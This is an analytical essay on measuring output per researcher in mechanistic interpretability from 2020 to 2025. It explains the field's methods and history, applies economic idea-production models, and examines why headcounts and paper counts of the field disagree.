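# Measuring output per researcher in mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2025

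## What mechanistic interpretability is and why output per researcher matters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. A neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, so nobody specifies how the finished network works. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a lay summary by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, says that language models, the networks that produce text piece by piece, learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

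Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers can see every weight and every intermediate value (an "activation") in a neural network, and the only thing missing is what those values mean. Researchers can also run an experiment that no neuroscientist can run on a person. They put the same input through the same network twice, change one internal value the second time, and see whether the answer changes.

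*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's usual work into three steps. Researchers split a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If it fails, they look for a better split or a better hypothesis. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to working back from a compiled program to human-readable source code, and "reverse engineering" has been the standard description since.

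### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

The induction head is a good example of what such work finds. Suppose a language model has to continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The model contains attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. One head, in an early layer, copies to each word's position a record of the word before it, so the position of "sat" now records that "cat" came just before. A second head, the induction head, is in a later layer and operates at the final "cat". It finds the earlier position whose record matches "cat", which is the position of "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The same two heads will continue any repeated pattern.

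Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by feeding models repeated random sequences, so that knowledge of English could not help. They also argued that these heads account for most of a language model's ability to make better predictions as a text gets longer. For this they analysed 34 models over the course of training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. They rated the evidence as strong and causal for the smallest models, but only correlational for large ones. Anyone measuring the field's output has to decide whether to count this work as one paper, one circuit, or one well-supported finding and one weaker one.

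The vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A feature typically responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the image-recognition network that the paper studies, one circuit detects cars by combining features for windows at the top of an image patch with features for wheels at the bottom.

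Single neurons are often the wrong place to look for features, though they would be a convenient one, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. The probable cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

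Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo this. An SAE is a small extra network trained to re-express another network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The features often match concepts that people recognise, though imperfectly.

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another while a model answers one particular prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build theirs with a relative of the SAE that imitates part of the model's computation. The nodes are mainly active features, pieces of the prompt and possible outputs, and each edge shows how strongly one node directly affects another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas.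 The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". To check the path in the model itself, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were among the successes.

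### From "Zoom In" to attribution graphs

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit Chris Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" and trace its first public use to a series of articles by OpenAI researchers on circuits in image recognition networks. The series began with *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from the dominant technique at the time, saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision.

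Several of the people involved moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues analyzed simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their versions had at most two layers, made up only of attention heads, while GPT-3, the model they used for comparison, has 96 layers. The induction-head paper followed in March 2022, and later that year a study of superposition in toy models described the problem that SAEs were meant to solve.

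SAEs became popular after an Anthropic team published promising results with them in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. Attribution graphs followed in March 2025, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku from a replacement network with 30 million features. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws these graphs for popular models whose weights anyone can download.

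In five years, researchers went from studying an image classifier to toy language models to a commercial product. The cost of an experiment also changed, which makes it awkward to count a 2020 finding and a 2025 finding as equal units.

### Four meanings of one name

Measuring output per researcher requires deciding who counts as a researcher in the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability", two technical and two cultural.

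In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that identifies causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations. Work on induction heads meets this definition, but studies that only compare inputs with outputs, or only find a correlation between an activation and a concept, do not. Some researchers would also require a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude most of the field's early work, including the work on induction heads, which are only one part of such a path.

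In the broad technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is any research that describes a model's internals. This includes probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier on a network's activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as a word's grammatical role. It also includes work in natural language processing (NLP), where researchers were publishing such analyses by 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018.

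In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic interpretability is the research produced by one community, which grew up around the circuits work and drew many of its members from outside NLP, often because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers on this basis by the lead authors' background and professional networks, and a paper's method need not matter. The results can be odd, as in Nanda's 2022 guide to the field, which listed activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic but listed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

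The last sense, the broad cultural one, covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it spread because anything called mechanistic was attracting grants and students, so NLP researchers who had been doing similar work for years began to use the word.

Each sense gives the field a different size and growth rate. Wiblin's description of a field "exploding from a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today" fits the narrow cultural sense. Under the broad technical sense, the field already had an established research community in 2020, so it grew by a smaller multiple over the same five years. Under the broad cultural sense, the field can grow even if nobody new takes up the research, because existing researchers who adopt the label are counted as new members.

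The ratio of output to people can be more inaccurate than either number alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people in the mechanistic community write 100 papers in a year, while 150 NLP researchers write 150 papers on the internals of models. The community produces two papers per person, and the two groups together produce 250 papers from 200 people, or 1.25 each. The next year everyone writes exactly as much as before, but the NLP researchers start calling their work mechanistic. An analyst who searches for papers by keyword and counts people by community now finds 250 papers from 50 people, so output per researcher appears to have risen from two to five when only the wording has changed.

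Keyword searches for "mechanistic interpretability" can miss relevant papers and return irrelevant ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), who surveyed the literature through academic databases in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call these problems "exclusion" and "broadness". Exclusion occurs when relevant papers never use the term, and it is made worse because so much early work appeared on blogs and forums that the databases do not index. Broadness occurs because biologists and physicists also write about mechanisms. The phrase alone returned just 24 papers in Web of Science in April 2025, while most of the results in PubMed, a medical database, were about medicine. A usable figure for output per researcher needs to define the field the same way when counting papers and when counting researchers, in every year it covers.

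### The question

Output per researcher is a field's research output over some period divided by the number of people who produced it. It matters to anyone deciding where the next researcher should go, such as a funder or a student choosing a subject.

Such a choice usually starts from diminishing returns. Donny Feng, explaining a framework that effective altruists use to compare causes, reasons that if each additional unit of resources achieves a little less than the one before, an extra unit does more good where few have already been spent. Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the difficulties of judging how neglected a cause is, explains that where society has invested heavily, the most promising opportunities have probably been taken, leaving weaker ones. But Oesterheld (2020) also argues that it is hard to infer the value of investing more from the amount already invested. *Is neglectedness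 a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the same rule of thumb, considers the possibility of increasing returns as a separate case.

A young field is the obvious place to look for increasing returns, in the informal sense that output grows faster than membership. Its first members have to invent the concepts, write the software and teach themselves. Olah and colleagues described interpretability this way in 2020. They borrowed from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn the idea of a field without a paradigm, where people agree neither on what to study nor on how to judge the results, and where, they wrote, "researchers struggle to be productive". If newcomers in 2024 inherited working tools and settled definitions, they might each have achieved more than the pioneers did. But it is far from certain that interpretability ever got past this stage, since Lindsey and colleagues were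 still calling it "pre-paradigmatic" in March 2025.

Informed opinion does not settle the matter either. The published summary of Nanda's interview with Wiblin has one heading on why the field is "probably too popular" relative to other AI safety research, and another on why it still needs people. The two points are compatible, but the first may discourage a prospective recruit while the second encourages them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is much harsher and makes its case under the heading "High Investment, No Returns".

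The funder's decision depends on marginal output, the amount that one more person would add. In this argument, people most often ask for evidence that output per researcher is rising, but that figure is an average and can rise even when marginal output is low. For example, a good software library may make everyone more productive in a field where the latest recruit has little left to do.

There is also no agreed unit of output. Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field had no shared sense of how to evaluate its work, so every available measure is a stand-in for something harder to observe:

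- **Papers** measure the volume of finished, written-up work. *Zoom In* has six authors and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27, and in a simple tally each is one paper.
- **Citations** are meant to capture influence, through how often other authors refer to a piece of work.
- **Reuse** is a stricter test of influence, because it requires later researchers to run, test or extend the earlier work and ignores those who merely mention it.
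- **Replications** show how much of the output is sound, by whether a result comes out again with an independent implementation or in a different model. The Dallas example has passed a test of this kind: *ADAG* (2026) cites a study that found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer.
- **Released tools and datasets** capture work that makes other people's research possible, such as Anthropic's circuit-tracing library, which a count of papers can miss altogether.

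## What theory says would make output per researcher rise

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation relating research effort to new ideas. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to model total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour, capital and other inputs. Others have since applied it to single technologies, such as computer hardware and crops. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting the equation to data, call it the Jones law of motion:

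(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

For a research field, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is the stock of results that the field has accumulated so far.
- dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to that stock, for instance the number of new results in a year. Dividing it by A gives the stock's percentage growth rate.
- I is the research input, here the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) stands for everything else that affects how much a researcher gets done.
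- β (beta) describes how growth slows as the stock gets larger. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps the stock growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, they add the same number of results every year, and if β is above 1 they add fewer each year.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.5, they produce about 1.4 times as much.

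In the original law, θ is constant, but here it has to be able to change because the computers and software that interpretability researchers use improve every year.

### Three sources of growth

Multiplying both sides of the law by A gives the field's output, dA/dt. Dividing that by I gives output per researcher:

output per researcher = θA^(1−β)I^(λ−1)

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add up, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. So:

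growth of output per researcher = growth of θ + (1 − β) × growth of A + (λ − 1) × growth of I

The first term is outside help, which includes cheaper compute, AI coding assistants and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Compute probably matters more in AI than in most sciences. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) included computing capital as a separate input and estimated that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American science and engineering.

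The second term is the help that researchers get from earlier results. If β is below 1, a larger stock of results makes each researcher more productive, which economists call standing on the shoulders of giants. If β is above 1, the easy discoveries have already been made and a larger stock is associated with lower output, which they call fishing out. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates of this effect and found an average slightly below one. That average corresponds to 1 − β, so a stock 10 per cent larger would be associated with almost 10 per cent more new knowledge. The estimates tend to be lower when economists measure the stock by something other than patents.

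The third term is the effect of having more people at once. It is positive only if λ is above 1, which requires researchers to complement one another, as when one person's tool lets five others run experiments they could not have run alone. If several teams are racing to the same result, λ is below 1, and the term becomes more negative the faster the field grows. Evidence from other fields points strongly towards duplication. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a second pooled analysis, found an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, with everything else fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 15 per cent, and output per researcher falls by 43 per cent. The analysis also found some publication bias, and higher values of λ in studies that measured research effort by labour, as a study of interpretability would.

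So output per researcher can rise even in a field where adding researchers makes each one less productive. Suppose, with invented figures, that λ and β are both 0.5, and that headcount grows at 40 per cent a year, the stock of results at 50 per cent and θ at 10 per cent. Output per researcher then grows by 10 + 25 − 20 = 15 per cent a year. Someone who saw only the 15 per cent might conclude that the field had become more productive by getting bigger, when crowding had reduced that growth by 20 percentage points a year.

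Over a longer period the second and third terms are linked, because today's researchers produce the stock that later ones inherit. If A and I both grow at steady rates and θ is constant, A grows r times as fast as I, where r = λ/β. Output then grows as fast as the stock, so output per researcher rises if r is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Having r above 1 is easier than having λ above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5, so output per researcher rises as the field grows, despite much duplication. One could reasonably call this a delayed kind of increasing returns, since a bigger field leaves a bigger stock for later researchers. But it depends on people building on earlier results, and a count of papers doesn't measure whether they do.

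### Average output and the next researcher

Marginal output can fall while the average rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 researchers produce 40 results a year and that a 21st would add two more. Average and marginal output are both two. A few years later the field has 40 researchers and a good software library, and they produce 120 results a year, so the average has risen to three. But a 41st researcher would add only half a result, because several people are already working on every obvious question.

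Marginal output divided by average output is the elasticity at that moment, and in this example it has dropped from 1 to about 0.17. In the Jones law, marginal output is always λ times average output, so the two move together if λ is constant. Fitting the law with a constant λ therefore rules out a fall in marginal output relative to average output, which is the case a funder most needs to know about.

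Newcomers to a field may also differ in ability from the people already there. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) found that American researchers who left research earned less than those who stayed. Assuming that people close to the margin are the most likely to move, they took this as evidence that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. They estimated that average ability among American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. They argue that this part of the decline in research productivity is temporary and should fade once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce. A small field that suddenly becomes fashionable could see a similar fall in average ability, although it could also attract stronger people than it had at the start.

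### How a headcount error reverses the answer

The simplest way to look for increasing returns is to compare growth in output with growth in headcount over the period. If output grew by a factor of x and the number of researchers by a factor of y, the elasticity is ln x / ln y. An elasticity above 1 means output per researcher rose.

In a hypothetical field, output grew sixfold in five years. If the number of researchers grew fourfold, the elasticity is ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.29, and output per researcher rose by half. If the number grew eightfold, the elasticity is ln 6 / ln 8 = 0.86, and output per researcher fell by a quarter.

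A small error in headcount could explain the difference between the two answers. If the field ended the period with 80 people, the answers differ only in whether it began with 20 or 10. Headcounts for the early years are not precise enough to rule out an error of ten people, whose work in 2020 may or may not have counted as interpretability. Even if 1.29 were correct, it would not be an estimate of λ, because it combines the effect of headcount with the effects of better tools and earlier results.

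### What economists have found in other fields

The best-known application of these ideas, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), found that, across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is an "effective" number of researchers, calculated by dividing the industry's research spending by researchers' wages.

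Their definition of productivity differs from output per researcher. They divide the percentage growth rate of A by the number of researchers, whereas a count of papers per person divides the absolute amount of new output. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, illustrates the difference with a culinary scientist who invents one recipe a year. One new recipe is growth of 10 per cent when the world has 10 recipes, but only 1 per cent when it has 100. Productivity on the percentage measure therefore falls by nine tenths, although the scientist's yearly output is unchanged.

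In the law, with θ and headcount held fixed, the percentage measure falls whenever β is above 0, but new output per researcher falls only if β is above 1. Under Moore's law, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. The percentage measure therefore fell, but the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1, assuming λ is 1. With β that high, productivity falls on both measures.

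So their finding gives no direct reason to expect papers per interpretability researcher to fall. In the part of their study on medical research, Bloom and colleagues used publications as a measure of research effort and compared them with the years of life that the research saved. On that view, a rise in papers per person would mean only that each person was doing more work, and the output would be whatever the papers made possible.

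The decline also has exceptions. What's New Under the Sun points out that cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research effort, and that the years of life saved per medical publication or clinical trial rose at times, mostly before 1990. Output per researcher in a single field could plausibly rise for five years even if the general tendency is downward.

### Objections to the pessimistic reading

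Several economists dispute whether Bloom and colleagues measured ideas at all. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object to treating economic growth as a direct measure of new ideas, because regulation and market structure also affect growth. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeding. If breeders developed better seeds but farmers did not buy them, crop yields would stagnate and the breeders would appear to have stopped having ideas.

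Fort and colleagues counted patents instead, using census records on American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, and the elasticity of patents to research spending within the same firm rose from 0.26 to 0.48. They caution that these estimates are not causal and that many ideas never become patents. Both elasticities are well below 1, so a firm that raised its research budget by 10 per cent got less than 5 per cent more patents even in the best years. But the near-doubling is evidence that the return to extra research effort can change over time, whereas λ is usually assumed to be constant.

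A defender of the pessimistic view can reply that measurement errors would have to be very large to overturn the result. Besides raising yields, some corn research makes plants resistant to pests or drought. But research effort on corn rose by a factor of six to twenty, depending on the measure. What's New Under the Sun calculates that the share of that effort aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent for productivity to stay constant.

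Timing is a separate and probably more serious problem for a young field. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) criticises Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers that year. In agriculture, research can take decades to have its full effect, and its value later declines as pests evolve and better varieties appear. Interpretability moves much faster, but people still need time to learn the field and finish a project.

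Even a one-year delay between joining a field and publishing can produce a misleading trend. Suppose every researcher writes two papers a year, starting the year after joining. A field with 10, 20, 40 and 40 members in successive years publishes 20 papers in its second year, 40 in its third and 80 in its fourth, or one, one and two papers per member. Output per researcher appears to double in the fourth year, but only because the field stopped growing. Conversely, a sudden intake of students will lower the ratio for a year or so, even if they turn out to be excellent.

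*Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) summarises a critique by Alexey Guzey, who argues that total factor productivity is not a reliable measure of innovation. Guzey concludes that we don't really know whether research productivity is falling.

### Estimates for machine learning and software

The closest comparison to interpretability is machine learning itself. In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic, and progress by results on standard benchmarks, such as accuracy in classifying a fixed set of images. The thesis used 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone. According to What's New Under the Sun, research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold but progress did not visibly accelerate, so improvement per researcher fell. The same was true of natural language processing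 and of machine learning on graphs.

Four years later, *Estimating Idea Production*, which Besiroglu co-wrote, reached a more optimistic figure for the same field. Erdil and colleagues again counted authors but measured output by software efficiency, meaning how much less computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. They estimated r, the ratio that determines whether output per researcher rises in the long run, for several kinds of software and for the American economy.

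| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Output growth divided by input growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish (chess program) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

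The ranges in the last four rows are 90 per cent intervals. The figure for the American economy assumes that λ is positive. Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, and the measure here is how much experience they need. Logic solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to problems with linear constraints.

All four of the lower estimates are above 1, but the whole interval lies above 1 only for logic solvers. Each of the four combines a single figure for the average speed of progress over several years with prior assumptions about the parameters. Erdil and colleagues stress that this is too little data to check whether the law fits these fields at all.

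The two results for computer vision are consistent. Besiroglu's thesis tested whether the rate of progress per author was falling, while r compares growth in the level of efficiency with growth in the number of authors. As with transistors, the rate of progress per author can fall even while efficiency grows faster than the number of authors. Besiroglu's work can therefore be cited to support calling machine learning a field of either rising or falling productivity.

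### Fitting the law to six years

There are about six yearly observations of mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2025, which give five year-to-year changes. An analyst would have to use these to estimate θ, β, λ and the size of the random variation. This is barely possible in principle, since Erdil and colleagues put the minimum at four data points, but the measurement problems they describe are worse in a field this young.

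Nobody knows what the right input is. The number of researchers leaves out the compute they use and the results they borrow from elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues abandoned several case studies for this reason. For example, they had a good series for the falling price of light but could not construct one for all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it. Interpretability has borrowed from natural language processing and neuroscience, and it depends on language models that AI companies train for other purposes. If these contributions grew, an analyst who counted only interpretability researchers would credit them with the resulting gains.

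Another choice is how broadly to count researchers. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. They warn that the choice matters most in a new field, because a narrow group starts from a lower base and can grow much faster. Even in corn research, a long-established field, the narrow count of effort grew more than three times as much as the broad one. In interpretability, counting only the community around the early circuits work would therefore make output per researcher appear to fall, or to rise less, for the same body of results.

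Economists can use prices and quantities to measure output, and they still disagree. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of Chinese productivity growth from 1978 to 2004, one of 3.6 per cent a year and one close to zero. For software, researchers can fix a benchmark and measure how much computation a program needs to reach a given score. Interpretability has no equivalent of that score. An analyst could set A equal to the number of published papers, the number of confirmed circuits, or some measure of how much of a model's behaviour people can explain, and there is no reason to expect these to grow at similar rates. Even if researchers agreed to measure the share of behaviour explained, it would be unclear whether A should be that share, its logarithm or its exponential. Each choice gives a different β and possibly a different conclusion.

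Erdil and colleagues also propose a basic test for any measure of input, which is that the law should fit the data better with the measure than with λ set to 0. Setting λ to 0 means that progress happens at the same rate however many people are working. The measure of researchers in the American data from Bloom and colleagues failed this test (p = 0.13), so the data alone gave only weak evidence that the number of researchers influenced productivity. Most economists believe that it did, but they have to base that belief on other reasons.

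Part of the trouble was that the two series had risen together for decades, with a correlation of 0.974. When inputs and outputs both climb steadily, statistical methods cannot separate the effect of extra people from that of accumulated knowledge. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb multiplies the number of observations by one minus the squared correlation, which leaves about 3 useful observations out of 67. Six observations would leave about 0.3 at the same correlation, and just over one at a correlation of 0.9. The numbers of papers and researchers in interpretability both grew over these years, so their correlation is likely to be high.

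This problem affects λ and β separately but not their ratio, so a short series might still allow a rough estimate of r. Even that is risky. Testing effort on the chess program Stockfish grew by 23 per cent a year and the program's efficiency by 55 per cent. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives 2.4, which suggests strongly increasing output per unit of effort. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of efficiency and daily data on effort, so they could fit the full law, and they got 0.83, which is below 1, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true value could be above it. Interpretability has no such data, and a simple comparison of growth in papers with growth in researchers has the same weakness as the 2.4 estimate.

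The Stockfish data did pass the test against λ = 0 (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues were cautious about this result too, because people may work harder on a program when it seems to be improving quickly. The same effect is likely in interpretability, since researchers rushed into sparse autoencoders after the first promising results. A correlation between the number of researchers and the number of results would then partly reflect results attracting researchers. The standard remedy is to find something that changes the number of researchers without otherwise affecting progress, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing example even for chess.

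More years of data would help only slowly, especially if everything keeps growing together. It may be better to compare research groups, much as Fort and colleagues compared firms. They looked at whether a firm produced more patents after it spent more on research, allowing for changes that affected all firms in a given period. A similar study of interpretability would follow individual labs as they expanded, and could treat cheaper compute and better public tools as changes common to all of them. Labs tend to hire when their work is going well, so success could still be driving effort rather than the reverse, but the study would have dozens of observations instead of six.

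## Counts of researchers and of papers

Nobody seems to have published a yearly headcount of mechanistic interpretability researchers. Wiblin describes growth from a handful of people to hundreds, but this is an impression from the introduction to an interview and is too vague for calculating output per researcher. The most detailed count covers technical AI safety, the wider field of research on preventing harm from advanced AI. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese put its size at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and a 2025 update put it at about 600. One FTE is one person's full working time for a year, so two people each working half-time on safety make one FTE.

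### McAleese's count of AI safety researchers

McAleese looked for organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the number of researchers at each from staff pages on its website, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications. McAleese described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The 2025 list has 70 organisations, and those still active that year add up to 604 or 620 FTEs, depending on the version of the list. The curve that McAleese fitted to the yearly totals grows by 21 per cent a year.

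McAleese assigned each organisation one category and put ten organisations under interpretability. Anthropic has 40 FTEs, the company Goodfire 29, the research lab Transluce 15 and David Bau's academic group 12. The other six have between two and eight each, for a total of 122. This is a rough figure even for 2025, because the categories apply to whole organisations. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other safety research. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind is included in the company's 30 FTEs, which McAleese filed under miscellaneous research.

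The figures for earlier years are much less certain. In 2025, McAleese assumed that every organisation had been its present size since its founding. The 2022 version had assumed that each one started with a single person and grew linearly. The two assumptions give very different past headcounts for the ten interpretability organisations.

| Year | FTEs if size never changed | FTEs if growth was a straight line |
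|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

Both rules use the same ten guesses, but from 2023 to 2025 the number of researchers grows 1.9-fold under the first rule and more than fourfold under the second. Both give zero researchers for 2020, even though *Zoom In* came out of OpenAI that year, because McAleese put OpenAI under language-model safety.

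Readers of the 2025 update noticed the same problem in the totals. One, who had been around the field in 2015, remembered at most 30 people that year, compared with about 50 in the update, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The gap is larger for 2020. The listed organisations that already existed then add up to 154 FTEs, but a Vox article cited in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the number of people working full-time on technical safety at about 50. The field therefore grew either fourfold or twelvefold between 2020 and 2025, depending on which starting point is right.

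Estimates for past years also keep going up. In the 2022 version, the estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 researchers; in the 2025 version, it was more than 100. McAleese attributed the increase to the new rule and to organisations missing from the earlier list. One reader reasoned that if the pattern continues, the 2025 total is too low, and that the true number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher. Other estimates are far lower. In 2022, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that there were about ten safety groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 people in total, a third of McAleese's figure for the same year.

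Many of the researchers McAleese missed are probably at universities. The list covers organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out most academics who study the same problems under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the Center had 18 technical FTEs, while the list gave ten. The list also overcounts somewhat, because not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research. But the undercount could be especially large for interpretability, because most of the NLP researchers in the field work outside AI safety organisations.

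### FTEs, authors and attendees

Funders pay for people's time, so the FTE is their natural unit, but outsiders can rarely observe how people spend that time. Authors are easier to count because their names are public. Workshop attendance is easier still, if the organisers report it. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a 2026 event, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say the previous workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted more than 600 people.

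That is five times the 122 FTEs in McAleese's interpretability category, but the two figures are compatible because they count different things. A doctoral student who spends a quarter of the year on one interpretability paper counts as a quarter of an FTE, one author and perhaps one attendee. An engineer who builds internal tools at Anthropic all year counts as one FTE and may not be an author. A computer vision researcher who was already at NeurIPS and came to hear one talk counts only as an attendee.

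The choice between counting authors and counting FTEs affects growth as well as size. If a fashionable field attracts more people who work on it part-time, the number of authors grows faster than the number of FTEs. Output per author then falls relative to output per FTE, even if nobody works more slowly.

### Why paper counts disagree

Actual yearly counts exist for papers, though only for a few years. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, assigned topics to 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. The conferences are ACL (language processing), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give yearly counts for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database.

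| Papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| All topics, five conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |

Both series grew 7.7-fold, but over different periods. Between 2023 and 2024, the only interval they share, the number of conference papers slightly more than doubled and the number of database entries rose 2.6-fold.

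Some of the growth in conference papers occurred because the conferences accepted 1.6 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023. Mechanistic interpretability's share of accepted papers rose 4.7-fold, from 0.11 to 0.51 per cent. The size of the growth is also uncertain because the starting count was very small. If the number of papers varies randomly around an underlying rate, counts of 13 and 100 are consistent with that rate having grown anywhere from about fourfold to fourteenfold.

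These counts depend heavily on how papers are labeled. Khanbayov and Kurban used a program to extract characteristic phrases from titles and, where available, authors' keywords, and then merged variants of the same term. A paper about circuits that never uses the field's name could end up under another topic, such as plain "interpretability", which they track separately and which also grew more than fourfold after 2022. A label may miss many relevant papers. In their data for 2025, 1,296 papers had the label "large language models", a bigger topic, but 3,720 had a keyword containing "language model".

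They also found mechanistic interpretability papers at only three of the five conferences. They left out workshops and the "findings" tracks for papers outside the main programme, and they acknowledge that this may undercount new topics, which often appear first at workshops.

Alice Rigg used a slower method for one conference, searching the ICLR 2025 submissions for words such as "mechanistic", "sparse" and "SAE" and skimming about 4,000 titles. The resulting list has more than 120 entries. Some of these submissions will have been rejected, and the search terms were broad enough to include papers on other kinds of interpretability. Still, Rigg found more candidates at one conference than Khanbayov and Kurban found using their labels at all five that year.

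The Web of Science figures are lower still and vary between searches. The three yearly counts add up to 35, but the same phrase returned only 24 papers in total in April 2025. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka may have run the searches on different dates. A small change of wording makes an even larger difference. For 2024, "mechanistic interpretation" combined with "machine learning" returned five papers, compared with 23 for "mechanistic interpretability".

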